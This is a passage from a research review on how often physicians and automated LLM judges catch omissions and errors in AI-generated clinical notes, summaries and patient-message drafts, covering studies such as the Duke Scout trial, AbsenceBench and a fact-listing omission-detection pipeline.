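- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent attention
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

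According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each fault. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts and that only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty reply without changing a word. Another four to eight edited the reply but didn't fix the fault, and an edit log would have recorded them as active reviewers.

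Even so, in the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, which would resemble the operator omission errors in automation research. If so, the results could be worse in a clinic where far fewer than four in 18 drafts have a serious fault. But physicians may take more care when a real child's health depends on the reply.

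Physicians may have noticed faults that they didn't correct. Some may have seen the mistake in the medicine's name and assumed that the patient would understand. That explanation seems less plausible for the ketoacidosis.

### Whether omissions and factual errors are equally hard to catch

Two of the four faults were false or outdated statements, and the other two were missing warnings. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They infer that poor detection of omissions is a weakness of automated checkers rather than of review in general. If this is right, the common claim that omissions are harder for people to spot needs revising.

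The experiment is too small to show whether physicians catch factual errors and omissions at different rates. Each of the 20 physicians had two faults of each kind to catch, which gives 40 chances per kind. With a catch rate of about one-third for both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 21 percentage points either way. The true rates could be 40% for such factual errors and 25% for such omissions, or the reverse.

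That calculation also treats the four drafts as fixed, but the choice of faults may matter more than the number of physicians. Two examples can't represent all the ways a reply can be wrong or incomplete. If Biro and colleagues had planted a tenfold overdose instead of the mistake in the medicine's name, far more physicians might have caught it, and factual errors would have looked easier to catch.

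A missing warning also differs from a missing fact. The patient's message was on the screen and described the symptoms, so a physician could work out from it and her training that the reply should have called for urgent care. Under the definition used for summaries, the draft hadn't omitted information from its source, because the warning wasn't in the message and had to be inferred from it. The reply about the child also gave advice about stomach viruses, the wrong illness, and a doctor could recognise that mistake without thinking about what was absent.

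The knee note contains nothing comparable to those symptoms. A doctor who reads that ibuprofen helps can't deduce that the patient once had a bleeding ulcer. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often a later reader would notice a missing fact, although it may better indicate how often the clinician signing the note would.

### Radiologists looking for missing words

Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, provide more examples of omissions, though in reports written by staff at a Chinese hospital, not in AI drafts. The test set had 100 reports of emergency scans and X-rays, and the researchers introduced 64 errors into 50 of them. Twelve of the errors were omissions, and the others included spelling mistakes, wrongly inserted words and confusions of left and right.

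Twelve radiologists searched the reports for errors. Individually, they caught between five and 11 of the 12 omissions, or 42% to 92%. The abstract gives one trainee a score of 25%, but the detailed results credit that trainee with five omissions, which is 42%. Adding up the detailed results by experience gives these averages:

| Radiologists | Omissions caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|
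| Four senior radiologists | 75% | 82% |
| Four attending radiologists | 67% | 67% |
| Four residents (trainees) | 44% | 46% |
| All twelve | 62% | 65% |

Omissions were again about as easy to catch as other errors, and experience made a large difference in catching both. The individual scores are uncertain because there were only 12 omissions, but the overall pattern is based on 144 attempts to find one.

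The catch rates were higher than in Biro's experiment, probably for several reasons. The radiologists knew their task was to find errors, and half of the reports contained some. They spent about two to three minutes on each report. A physician answering messages has to deal with the patient's problem as well as check the draft.

The omissions may also have been easier to notice. Shen and colleagues use "omission" for missing words or phrases, such as a "no" dropped from "no fracture". In one of their examples, the findings section describes thickened sinuses with fluid in them, but the conclusion reads "Normal study". A radiologist can catch this by comparing the conclusion with the findings a few lines above. If the fluid had been missing from both sections, the report would have been consistent, and she would have needed the scan to notice the omission.

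When an AI scribe omits a fact from a clinical note, the rest of the note probably often contains nothing that would reveal the omission. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in a set of complete clinical notes appeared in more than one place. If a scribe leaves out one of the other 68%, the note has no second mention to show that it is missing.

Shen and colleagues also measured agreement between the readers. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.02, barely better than chance, to 0.66. Readers who catch different errors can make up for each other's misses, so a second reader may be worth having if the two work separately. The crews in Skitka's research, who gained nothing from working in pairs, were watching the same instruments together.

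### Three minutes to edit a draft

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a New York University study, found that physicians changed less of the AI text than of their colleagues' text. Ten residents edited AI and physician summaries of the same 100 hospital stays without being told which was which. They read a patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve a summary. In practice, clinicians rarely have two or three minutes to do nothing but look for errors. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then read the record for ten minutes and compared the edited versions.

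The attending physicians made 200 comparisons. On a scale from −10 to 10, where positive scores favour the AI version, they gave an average of 3.0 for completeness and about −1.0 for avoiding false or invented content. They rated the physician version more accurate in 26% of comparisons, usually slightly, and the AI version more accurate in 9.5%. They saw no difference in the rest.

William Small, who led the study, said in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. That may be why more errors survived in the AI versions. But the attending physicians rated only the edited accounts, so the AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible causes and acknowledge that three minutes may have been too little time. The software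 used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order.

The results for completeness are harder to interpret. Residents added an average of 197 characters to the AI drafts and 359 to the physicians' drafts. If the AI drafts were already more complete, as the attending physicians' ratings suggest, there was less to add. The fluency of the AI drafts could also have made residents less likely to look for omissions.

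The ratings can't fully separate these explanations, because the study defined "complete" as a thorough account of how the patient first presented, what treatment she received and how matters stood at discharge. A summary can cover all of that and still leave out the old ulcer. The attending physicians had no list of the facts in each record, and two of them gave the same pair an identical rating in fewer than half of cases. They could tell whether the expected parts were there, but to notice that an unexpected fact was missing, they would have had to come across it during ten minutes with several days of notes.

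NYU Langone, the university's health system, plans a randomised trial that will give the tool to some clinicians but not others and compare the quality of their notes. To detect omissions, the trial would need reviewers who know what each record contains.

### Links from the summary to the source

After the study, NYU Langone changed the tool so that every fact in a summary links to the clinical note it came from. This makes false statements much easier to check. A doctor who doubts that the patient started a new antibiotic on Thursday can open Thursday's note without searching the whole record.

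Links are attached to statements in the summary, so if the summary doesn't mention the ulcer, no link leads to it. A doctor who clicks every link and confirms every statement will still not learn about the ulcer.

Links can help readers notice partial omissions. Suppose the knee note says "osteoarthritis" and the link opens the sentence in which the doctor says it is probably early osteoarthritis, but he isn't sure. The reader can see at once that the doubt is missing from the summary. A doctor who opens a note to check one fact may also happen to notice another nearby that the summary omitted. This is more likely if the link opens the whole note than if it displays only the supporting sentence.

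The same links could make readers less careful about missing information, much as accurate alarms made people trust the all-clear in Wiczorek's experiment. A doctor who finds that ten links in a row support the summary may conclude that it is also complete. Small's study can't show whether this happens, because the hospital added the links afterwards.

A designer could reverse the links and highlight every passage of the record that the summary used, so that the reader could look through the rest. But the notes of a typical stay contain around 580 sentences, and almost all of them would be unhighlighted. The doctor would still have to read most of the chart, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

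### Why some gaps stand out

The psychological experiments suggest that people hardly notice missing information, while the radiologists caught 62% of the omissions in their reports. The two results are compatible if readers notice a gap only when they expected specific information that isn't there. A radiologist who has just read about fluid in the sinuses expects the conclusion to mention it, whereas someone reading about a fictional school has no reason to expect an argument about staying separate.

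This also fits the middling results. The physicians in Biro's experiment could have formed the right expectation, but only by first diagnosing the problem from the patient's message, which most didn't do. Brenner's participants expected a counterargument but didn't know what it would say. A vague expectation seems to do little to help readers notice an omission, which would explain why Gehlbach's participants could have unanswered questions and still feel well enough informed.

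Readers can catch mistakes that look odd on the page without such preparation. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often turn a sentence into nonsense, but summaries written by language models seldom read badly where something is missing.

Access to the source isn't enough for readers to notice omissions, because they still have to look for the right thing in it. In the CARE study, clinicians who had the source found only 50.4% of the omissions. When Lin's software suggested particular facts that might be missing, clinicians confirmed several per summary.

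If this idea is right, most prescribers reading the knee note would notice that it gives no dose for the paracetamol, because they expect a dose after the name of a drug. Few would notice that the ulcer is missing, although that omission is far more dangerous. Researchers could test this by removing facts of both kinds from the same notes, matching them for potential harm, and counting how many of each kind readers ask about. None of the experiments on clinicians described here made that comparison, so the explanation fits their results but remains a conjecture.

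If it is right, later readers, who have no memory of the visit, must rely on what notes usually contain and on questions they bring to the note. A doctor about to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug could decide before reading to check for ulcers, kidney disease and blood thinners, and would then see that none of them is mentioned in the note. She still wouldn't know whether the patient had no such history, nobody had asked, or the model had left out the answer, but she would have a reason to ask the patient.

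Such questions cover only what their author foresaw. The caretaker could have used a checklist for turning off the water, with lines for notices, parking and keys, but it would have protected the tenant's dialysis only if someone had thought to include medical equipment.

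## Experiments on knowledge and decisions after reading a summary

A reader who overlooks an omission may still decide correctly. For example, a doctor who reads the knee note that omits the ulcer might prescribe paracetamol alone because she avoids stronger painkillers in anyone over 65. The harm ratings that physicians gave to scribe drafts and chart summaries are predictions about such decisions. To measure the effects of omissions, researchers have to let people make decisions and compare the results.

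### A design that would isolate an omission

Suppose researchers prepare 20 invented patients, each with a long record and a question such as which painkiller to prescribe. A panel of experts agrees on the right answers in advance. Each doctor sees each patient once, and chance determines which of three versions she gets:

- **Source:** the full record.
- **Complete summary:** a short text with every fact the panel considers necessary.
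- **Summary with a known gap:** the same text without one of those facts.

Suppose that 80% of doctors avoid ibuprofen after reading the full record, 90% after reading the complete summary, and 40% after reading the same summary with the ulcer left out. The omission therefore lowers the share who avoid ibuprofen by 50 percentage points. Summarising raises it by 10 points, perhaps because some doctors overlooked the ulcer in the long record. Without testing the complete summary, researchers would see only a 40-point drop and couldn't separate the two effects.

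Few studies come close to this design. The school-merger experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues compared a complete text with one that lacked three arguments, and the omission shifted readers' recommendations. But the school was fictional, no recommendation was correct, and people had written the texts. The closest trials with AI tools and professional readers used real records, but they compared the record alone with the record plus a tool, and none deliberately left information out.

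### Questions about heart-failure patients

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues had eight physicians each review the same eight patients and answer 19 questions about each patient's heart-failure history. For some patients, the physicians had only the record. For the others, they also had a summary that a language model had written from earlier notes. As far as the researchers know, this was the first study to measure how physicians worked with AI clinical summaries instead of only rating the text.

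Physicians answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with a summary and 88.1% with the record alone (*p* = 0.42). They took 9.45 minutes with a summary and 10.30 minutes without one, which was also not a significant difference. With only about 30 questionnaires in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a real drop in accuracy of five percentage points, or about one question per patient.

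When a summary was available, physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. According to the abstract, they were right 88.0% of the time with summaries and 86.4% without, but this comparison groups answers by the source the physicians chose to use, and they may have used the summary for the easier questions.

The physicians used the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about dry weight (a patient's weight without excess fluid), but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. Perhaps the summaries often had no clear answer to the ACE inhibitor questions, and the physicians noticed because they were looking for one. However, the researchers built the summaries around a list of facts that matter in heart failure and asked only about heart failure. The trial therefore can't show whether a physician would overlook a condition that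 no question mentioned, such as a stomach ulcer.

Two other studies had similar results. *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* (2013) found that clinicians answered correctly 80% of the time with computer-generated summaries and 75% with the full records, again not a significant difference. HealthExec reports that 12 gastroenterologists at Stanford answered questions 18% faster, and about as accurately, with an AI tool that organised referral records.

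### The Scout trial at Duke

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, a tool that searches a patient's whole record and writes an answer in which each claim links to its source. Twenty staff at Duke University's health system, including clinicians, each filled in forms for ten patients, for a total of 200 cases across seven specialties. Transplant staff, for example, had to list the date dialysis started, any blood transfusions and the latest heart scan.

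Each participant was randomly assigned to use Scout for either the first five patients or the last five, and had only the record for the others. In each specialty, the senior physician who had chosen the patients scored the forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones involved Scout.

| Measure | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | −38% (−44% to −31%) |
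| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | 0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | 0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | 0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

On the scoring guide, a completeness score of 7 means that one moderately important item is missing or lacks enough detail, and an 8 means that the form is missing only one or two secondary items. People who could see the entire record still left things out, but they left out less when they used the tool.

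This is encouraging for AI summaries, but the forms made the task easier by telling participants, and through them Scout, what to look for. In a three-month pilot, 54% of the 6,641 queries to Scout asked for broad summaries or similar general documentation, and users making such requests may not specify which facts they need. The trial also scored how well participants filled in the forms and did not measure how they treated patients. Scout's developers ran the trial, and each specialty had only two to six participants and one scorer.

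Participants in the trial rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, although the scorers disagreed. Such doubt is healthier than the misplaced confidence of the pilots and students in automation research, but the participants were new to the tool. Gao and colleagues want to know how trust changes with longer use.

An automated check of Scout's answers to all 70 tasks flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 47 of the answers. The researchers examined five answers by hand and found that the record supported 11 of the 17 flagged claims in them. Some of the genuine errors repeated an old finding that a newer note contradicted. The check covered only the claims in Scout's answers, so these figures don't count omissions, which Gao and colleagues list among the errors that still need study.

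Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* describes a plan for a larger trial, with 150 participants, comparing clinicians who have a summarising tool called Evidently with clinicians who review charts as usual. The trial could show the effects of omissions only if someone also checks the summaries against the charts.

### Knowing less from the same facts

Readers may learn less from a summary than from its source, even if the summary omits nothing. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, found signs of this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People used either a language model or an ordinary web search to research a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. They then wrote advice on it for a friend, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

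People who had researched a topic with a language model gained shallower knowledge than those who had used web search, and they wrote less informative advice. In one experiment, described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. The raters found advice from writers who had used a language model less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

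In some of the experiments, both groups received the same facts, so missing information can't explain the difference there. Melumad and Yun attribute it to readers of a ready-made synthesis not having to find, compare and combine sources themselves.

PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that participants were paid the same no matter how good their advice was. A doctor or caseworker has more reason to read closely. The experiments also did not score decisions against a right answer, since there are many good ways to grow vegetables.

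These results don't conflict with the trials on patient records. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, accepts that language models suit people who want a quick fact. A patient's dry weight is that kind of fact. Deciding whether a frail man can manage alone at home is more like the advice task, because a caseworker has to understand how his illnesses, his flat and his family affect one another. A trial that tests only for separate facts could miss a loss of this understanding.

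### Two accurate summaries, two decisions

In a 2024 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, Katherine Goodman, Yi and Morgan argue that accuracy is too low a standard for clinical summaries. Many different summaries of the same record can be accurate, but they warn that differences in length, organisation and tone could all "nudge clinician interpretations" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*).

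In an invented case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department after two days of breathlessness, with pain when he breathes in. He has a cough and a temperature of 37.9 °C, and his wife has a chest infection. He also flew home from Sydney three days ago, and one of his calves has been sore since.

| Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|
| Breathless for two days, with pain on breathing in. Cough and temperature of 37.9 °C. Wife has a chest infection. | Breathless for two days, with pain on breathing in. Long flight from Sydney three days ago. One calf sore since the flight. |

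Both summaries are true. Summary A suggests pneumonia, and a doctor who reads it may prescribe antibiotics. Summary B suggests a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lung, and a doctor who reads it will probably order an urgent scan.

Including every fact doesn't fully solve the problem. If a longer summary opens with the cough, the temperature and the wife's infection, and mentions the flight and the calf only in a last line headed "Other", a hurried doctor could settle on pneumonia before she reaches the end.

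EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a test in which Goodman asked ChatGPT-4 to summarise a small sample of clinical documents. Given the same instruction and the same discharge documents, ChatGPT-4 produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the history. Its summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the request mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. A doctor who mentions that she suspects pneumonia could therefore take such a summary as independent support for her suspicion.

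The viewpoint shows that summaries vary, but it didn't test whether doctors decide differently after reading them. It relies on older research in which the framing of information changed clinical decisions, and it calls for clinical studies. It also calls for the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, to make clear that some requests turn a summariser into a medical device, such as a request for the history relevant to a patient's risk of heart failure.

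An experiment could randomly give doctors summary A or summary B and count how many in each group order the scan. The effect would probably be smaller than the swing among Gehlbach's readers, because doctors can ask questions and examine the patient's legs. It would probably be larger for someone who decides from the file alone, such as an insurer's reviewer.

### What the reader would otherwise have read

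All this may be too strict a standard, because it compares a summary with a source that someone has read properly. A doctor with a few minutes per patient won't read a month of notes whether or not she has a summary, so the fair comparison is with what she would have read without one.

Even people who search the source carefully miss things. With the full record and about ten minutes per patient, physicians in the heart-failure trial still got 12% of the answers wrong. Summaries written by colleagues can also leave out important information. Raters in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found that one clinician had made a significant omission.

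Suppose a record contains 20 key facts and a summary omits 5% of them, so a doctor who reads the summary learns 19. If each fact appears once and the facts are evenly spread, a doctor who has no summary and skims 60% of the record comes across only 12.

A reader who skims a document is less likely to miss a fact that is repeated. If the fact appears in *k* places, and each has an independent 60% chance of being in the part she reads, her chance of missing every mention is 0.4ᵏ. The summary is the better choice whenever it is less likely than that to omit the fact.

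| Mentions of each fact | Skimmer finds | Summary wins if it loses less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 94% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 97% | 2.6% |

A summary that omits 5% of the facts therefore conveys more of them than skimming the source does, until the source states each fact about four times. A summary that omits 20%, roughly the rate at which scribes omitted listed facts in the audit by Anderson and colleagues, conveys more than skimming only if most facts appear just once in the source.

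Assuming that a reader skims 60% is also generous for a long hospital record. At 15 words a sentence, a stay with 580 sentences of notes comes to 8,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 14% of that in five minutes. Experienced doctors do better than this suggests because they know which notes to open first. A doctor who finds 95% of the key facts in the 60% she reads does as well as the summary.

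A low average loss can hide a high chance of losing the facts that matter most. Suppose the model omits the ulcer half the time, because it appears once in an old note, but omits each of the other 19 facts only 2.6% of the time. The average loss is still 5%. The reader of the summary learns far more about the patient than the skimmer does, but has only a 50% chance of learning about the ulcer, compared with 60% for the skimmer, so the skimmer is in a better position to make a decision about painkillers.

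The skimmer also knows that she has skipped two-fifths of the record, so she has a reason to ask the patient about earlier illnesses. To match the summary on facts that appear once, her questions would have to recover seven-eighths of what she missed, which is a lot to expect of a short conversation. For a single decision, though, she only needs to ask the right question. A doctor about to prescribe ibuprofen can search the record for "ulcer" in a few seconds, and she can do the same after reading a summary if she thinks to.

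## Automated checks for missing information

Software that compares every summary with its source could in principle find missing facts that nobody had thought to look for. The usual tool is an *LLM judge*, a second language model that receives both texts and reports faults in the summary. A judge can check a note for less than a cent, which makes it attractive to anyone with thousands to check.

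### Why absence is hard for a model to check

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find missing text when nobody has to judge its importance. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. They gave 14 models the complete and shortened versions and asked for the missing lines, a task that a simple program could do perfectly.

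The researchers scored the answers with *F1*, which combines the share of missing lines the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. A model that copied out the whole poem would score badly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code.

Models did far better at finding additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. These scores may slightly overstate how well the models find additions, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem more than an ordinary extra line would.

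The researchers explain this through *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other parts of a text as it processes each word. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position in the text to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the explanation, but a marker also shows where text is missing, which would help whatever the cause.

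All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. But checking a clinical note is harder, because the note rewords almost everything and most of what it leaves out should be left out. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, and a good note may lack only one important fact. Markers can't help here, because placing them requires already knowing where the omissions are.

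### Why clinicians' notes could not serve as the answer key

For a test of judges in August 2026, Fox and colleagues, who also ran the census of 565 scribe notes, needed clinical notes with known gaps. Public collections pair recorded or simulated consultations with clinician-written notes, which researchers often treat as correct. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts. In every note, it found at least one discrepancy that could affect the patient's understanding or care. The 53 British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the 45 American ones 7.1.

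Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, in the British notes. In other cases, the note left out the doctor's uncertainty. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. If researchers used such notes as the answer key, a judge that correctly reported a missing fact would lose marks whenever the clinician had also left it out.

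The audit is also a rare count of omissions in human notes, with about six important facts missing per British note. It doesn't show that clinicians omit more than scribes do, because the census used a much stricter test of what counted as an error. The British notes are also meant to be brief summaries, and the auditor was a single model applying a demanding standard.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts established in each conversation, other models checked the list, and the researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note. When they tried the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed.

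They then made 500 pairs, each consisting of a repaired note and a copy with one planted fault. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained an added or altered statement. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 44% failed a later check, mostly because the note still stated the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally.

### Judges find what is present

The main experiment tested eight designs for a judge, all using the same OpenAI model. The designs covered every combination of three choices: whether the researchers told the judge to check only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

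The first measure was how often a judge scored a faulty note below the faultless version of the same note. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

A clinic has no complete version of a note to compare it with, so the more practical measure of a judge is how often it flags notes assessed one at a time. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of complete notes that it flags. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes.

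Fox and colleagues then compared the usual remedies:

| Change to the judge | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about missing facts as well as false ones | 1–10% → 5–42% | 2–9% → 6–32% |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | 10–42% → 1–8% | 7–32% → 2–7% |
| Ask eight times instead of once | 1–40% → 2–42% | 2–32% → 2–32% |
| Delete the instruction that omissions are not errors | 16% → 13% | 12% → 12% |
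| Replace that instruction with one to report omissions | 16% → 26% | 12% → 12% |

The ranges cover the designs that share the other choices. The first two changes mostly raised or lowered detection and false alarms together, as changing an alarm's threshold does. The instruction to report omissions raised detection without adding false alarms, but the resulting judge still flagged one in eight complete notes.

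The researchers also let software rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that did better on practice notes. The improvements disappeared on consultations the software had not seen. In one case, the original prompt caught 17 of 131 omissions and the rewritten one caught 11.

These weak results vary by model. When Fox and colleagues ran one of the designs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the complete ones, compared with 5% and 6% on the OpenAI model. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so extra reasoning may explain some of the difference. Gemini still detected false statements far more reliably than omissions, scoring 0.96 for false statements and 0.68 for omissions on the paired measure.

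### Listing the facts first

The question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look up. "Does the note mention the bleeding stomach ulcer in 2019?" does. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that turns the first kind of question into many of the second kind:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
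3. A model checks whether each fact is present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 complete notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions.

The second successful method was a single prompt instructing the model to list the facts and check them one by one. The automatic rewriting had produced this prompt, but it did poorly there because the model couldn't reason through the list. When the model could reason, the prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. It cost about 5 cents a note, versus 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check one line instead of rereading the whole note.

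The list alone accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on the paired measure rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised the result to 0.79.

Averaging those verdicts can hide an omission. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. In a test on 47 consultations, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms. A vendor that monitors only average coverage would miss most of the omissions its own checks had found.

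The pipeline is worse than ordinary judges at finding false statements, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. A clinic would need a separate check for false statements.

Fox and colleagues work for the evaluation company Composo and designed the pipeline they tested, so they have an interest in its doing well. The benchmark might also favour the pipeline, because both start by listing facts from the transcript. A physician co-author reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight ordinary judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time. This is limited reassurance, because the physician helped design the study. A simpler fact-by-fact checker with different prompts ranked pairs about as well, which is better evidence. The researchers also published their data and reported poor results for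 Composo's own production judge (0.52 on omissions). Still, nobody outside the author group has reviewed the judges' verdicts on these notes.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes and 150 of them have an important omission, close to the rate in the census. At its benchmark rates, the pipeline would flag 24.6% of those 150 notes, or about 37, and 2.7% of the 850 sound notes, or about 23. Staff would reread 60 notes and find an important omission in 62% of them, which is a good use of their time.

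The other 940 notes carry no flag, but 113 of them (12%) have an omission, compared with 15% before the check. A reader who assumes an unflagged note is complete will be wrong about one time in eight.

The check could do harm because people come to rely on the absence of a flag. Suppose that without the check, readers would notice 50 of the 150 omissions, a third, which is roughly the share of faults that physicians caught in drafted replies to patients. With the check flagging 37, readers would need to find 13 of the remaining 113, or about 12%, to do as well. If the lack of a flag makes them so trusting that they find fewer, the clinic ends up with more undetected omissions than before.

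The false alarm rate is based on only three flagged notes, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.9% to 7.6%. The number of needless flags, estimated at 23, could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 65.

The rates changed much more when Fox and colleagues moved from the benchmark to real products. They ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. The table applies each set of rates to the same 1,000 notes.

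| Method and notes used to measure it | Omissions caught (of 150) | Sound notes flagged (of 850) | Flags that are right | Unflagged notes with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark | 37 | 23 | 62% | 12% |
| Single prompt, benchmark | 55 | 53 | 51% | 11% |
| Pipeline, vendor notes | 78 | 190 | 29% | 10% |
| Single prompt, vendor notes | 128 | 376 | 25% | 4% |

The single prompt would catch most of the omissions in vendor notes, but only by flagging half of all notes. Each benchmark note was complete apart from one planted gap, whereas real notes lack many small details. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each vendor note and 1.1 from each benchmark note.

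Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the census's strict review didn't count. The pipeline's flags were also fairly specific. It flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them it named the same missing fact as the panel.

After the researchers reset its threshold for vendor notes, the single prompt had a detection rate of 32.2% and a false alarm rate of 5.2%. They didn't reset the pipeline's threshold. A clinic that buys such a checker would have to set the threshold using its own notes, which means paying someone to compare a sample of them with the recordings.

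### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In 57 of the benchmark's omissions, the main statement of a fact was missing, but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, the ulcer might be missing from the patient's history, while the plan still includes advice to avoid ibuprofen because of a previous ulcer. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

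Both were right for a doctor who reads the whole note, since it still contains the fact. But the remaining statement was nearly always under a different heading (55 of 61 cases in the full set), so a pharmacist who reads only the medical history would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tried this.

### Finding the important facts in a long record

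A list of 39 facts is manageable for one consultation, but the notes from a hospital stay contain hundreds of sentences. A checker for charts has to identify which sentences matter before it checks whether a summary leaves any out.

MED-OMIT, an early method from a 2023 preprint by Schumacher and colleagues, bases this decision on diagnosis. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a model breaks a conversation into separate facts, marks those missing from the note, and weights each missing fact by its effect on a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This should work well for a breathless patient's long flight and sore calf. It may work badly for the woman with the painful knee, because her ulcer strongly affects which painkiller is safe but has little bearing on the diagnosis of her knee.

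*CARE* describes a method that scores importance and coverage directly, then chooses its thresholds so as to limit how much it misses:

1. **Label.** A powerful model (GPT-5) compares sample records with a human summary and an AI summary. It marks each source sentence as important or not, and as covered by the AI summary or not. A true omission is an important sentence that the AI summary doesn't cover.
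2. **Score.** A cheaper model, which doesn't see the human summary, rates each sentence's importance and coverage five times. The software averages the ratings into scores between 0 and 1.
3. **Select.** The software shows the reviewer every sentence whose importance is at least *τ* and whose non-coverage (1 minus coverage) is at least *γ*.
4. **Calibrate.** The software tries pairs of thresholds on the labelled sample, in a fixed order from lenient to strict. It tests whether each pair keeps the average share of missed omissions at or below a target, such as 15%, and stops at the first pair that fails. Among the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows reviewers the fewest sentences.

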